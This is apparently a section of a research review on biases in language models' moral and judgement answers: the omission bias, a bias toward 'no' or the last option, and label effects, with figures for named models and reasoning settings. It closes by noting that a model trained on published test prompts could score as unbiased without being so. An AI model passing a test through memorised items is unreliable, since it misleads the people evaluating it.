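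The final study looked for the source of these biases. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that a Llama 3.1 model trained as a chatbot had both the omission bias and the yes–no bias, but the same model before that training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. So chatbot training can make a model more biased than people, even if the text it first learned from does not. Whether this also holds for illusory patterns is unknown.

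#### Is less bias always better?

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that a bias can be an error in one situation and a useful adaptation in another, and that correcting it requires someone to decide which answer is right. For example, a self-driving car that always stays on course, even when swerving would hit fewer people, has an omission bias, but making it always swerve would not make it neutral.

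This objection is convincing for the forest and the stories, where a preference can be reasonable. Dentella and colleagues also apply it to the yes–no bias, but it is less convincing there, because a person asking for advice gains nothing from an answer that depends on whether the question contains "do it" or "refrain".

#### What one answer can hide

Even the yes–no bias turned out to be several effects. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' moral judgements, and concluded that earlier findings about those judgements do not hold up.

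Huang separated the effect of the words "yes" and "no" from the effect of their order in ten models. Each question came in versions with "yes" printed first and with "no" printed first, and each order received a score from −1 to 1. A model that answers "no" to everything scores −1, and one whose answers depend only on the dilemma scores 0. Half the sum of the two scores measures the effect of the word, and half the difference measures the effect of its position.

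Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored −0.91 when "yes" came first, which implies a score of −0.49 when "no" came first. The word "no" therefore contributed −0.70 to the −0.91, and its position as the last option contributed −0.21. Most of the model's apparent tendency to reject things came from a bias toward the word "no" and toward the last option.

GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed the reverse pattern. It seemed almost unbiased at first, with a score of only −0.08. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label stood for which answer. With these labels, Luna tended to choose the answer that affirmed whatever the question proposed, and its score of 0.42 was the largest of any model. The usual test, which only reverses the question, would have ranked Luna among the best models and Sonnet 4.5 last.

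Four versions of the forest task would separate such effects. They would vary which group, A or B, has the longer list and which group the instructions name first. People should get the same four versions, since a habit of taking the first option would affect them too.

Huang also had models answer in free text and used another model to record the decision in each answer. Models from two companies agreed on 99.3 percent of these records. The decisions matched ratings of each course of action fairly closely (median correlation 0.87). In the forest, free text would also allow the answer that the groups are equally good.

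### Newer models

There seem to be no results on Mai and colleagues' three tasks for models newer than GPT-5.2, and the existing results show no clear trend to extrapolate. OpenAI's two newer models were slightly closer to people than its two older ones in the forest task, but on average further from people in the story task. Newer models were also further from people than their predecessors in the hiring game.

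Huang's study includes newer models, among them GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. All of them had at least one measurable bias in how they answered, and the newest were not the least biased. The direction of bias also varied, as Cheung and colleagues' models mostly leaned towards "no" but Sonnet 5 leaned towards "yes". Huang did not set out to compare models with people, and a bias towards a word or a position is not an illusory pattern. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that illusions like those in the forest fade as models become more capable.

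The amount of reasoning may matter as much as the model's age. With reasoning switched off, Opus 5 tended to choose particular words, positions and labels, but at its maximum reasoning setting all these effects were small. A new comparison with people would therefore need to state the reasoning setting, and preferably test several. It would also need new materials, because Mai and colleagues have published their prompts and the answers they consider neutral. A future model may split its choices evenly between Groups A and B because the paper was in its training data.
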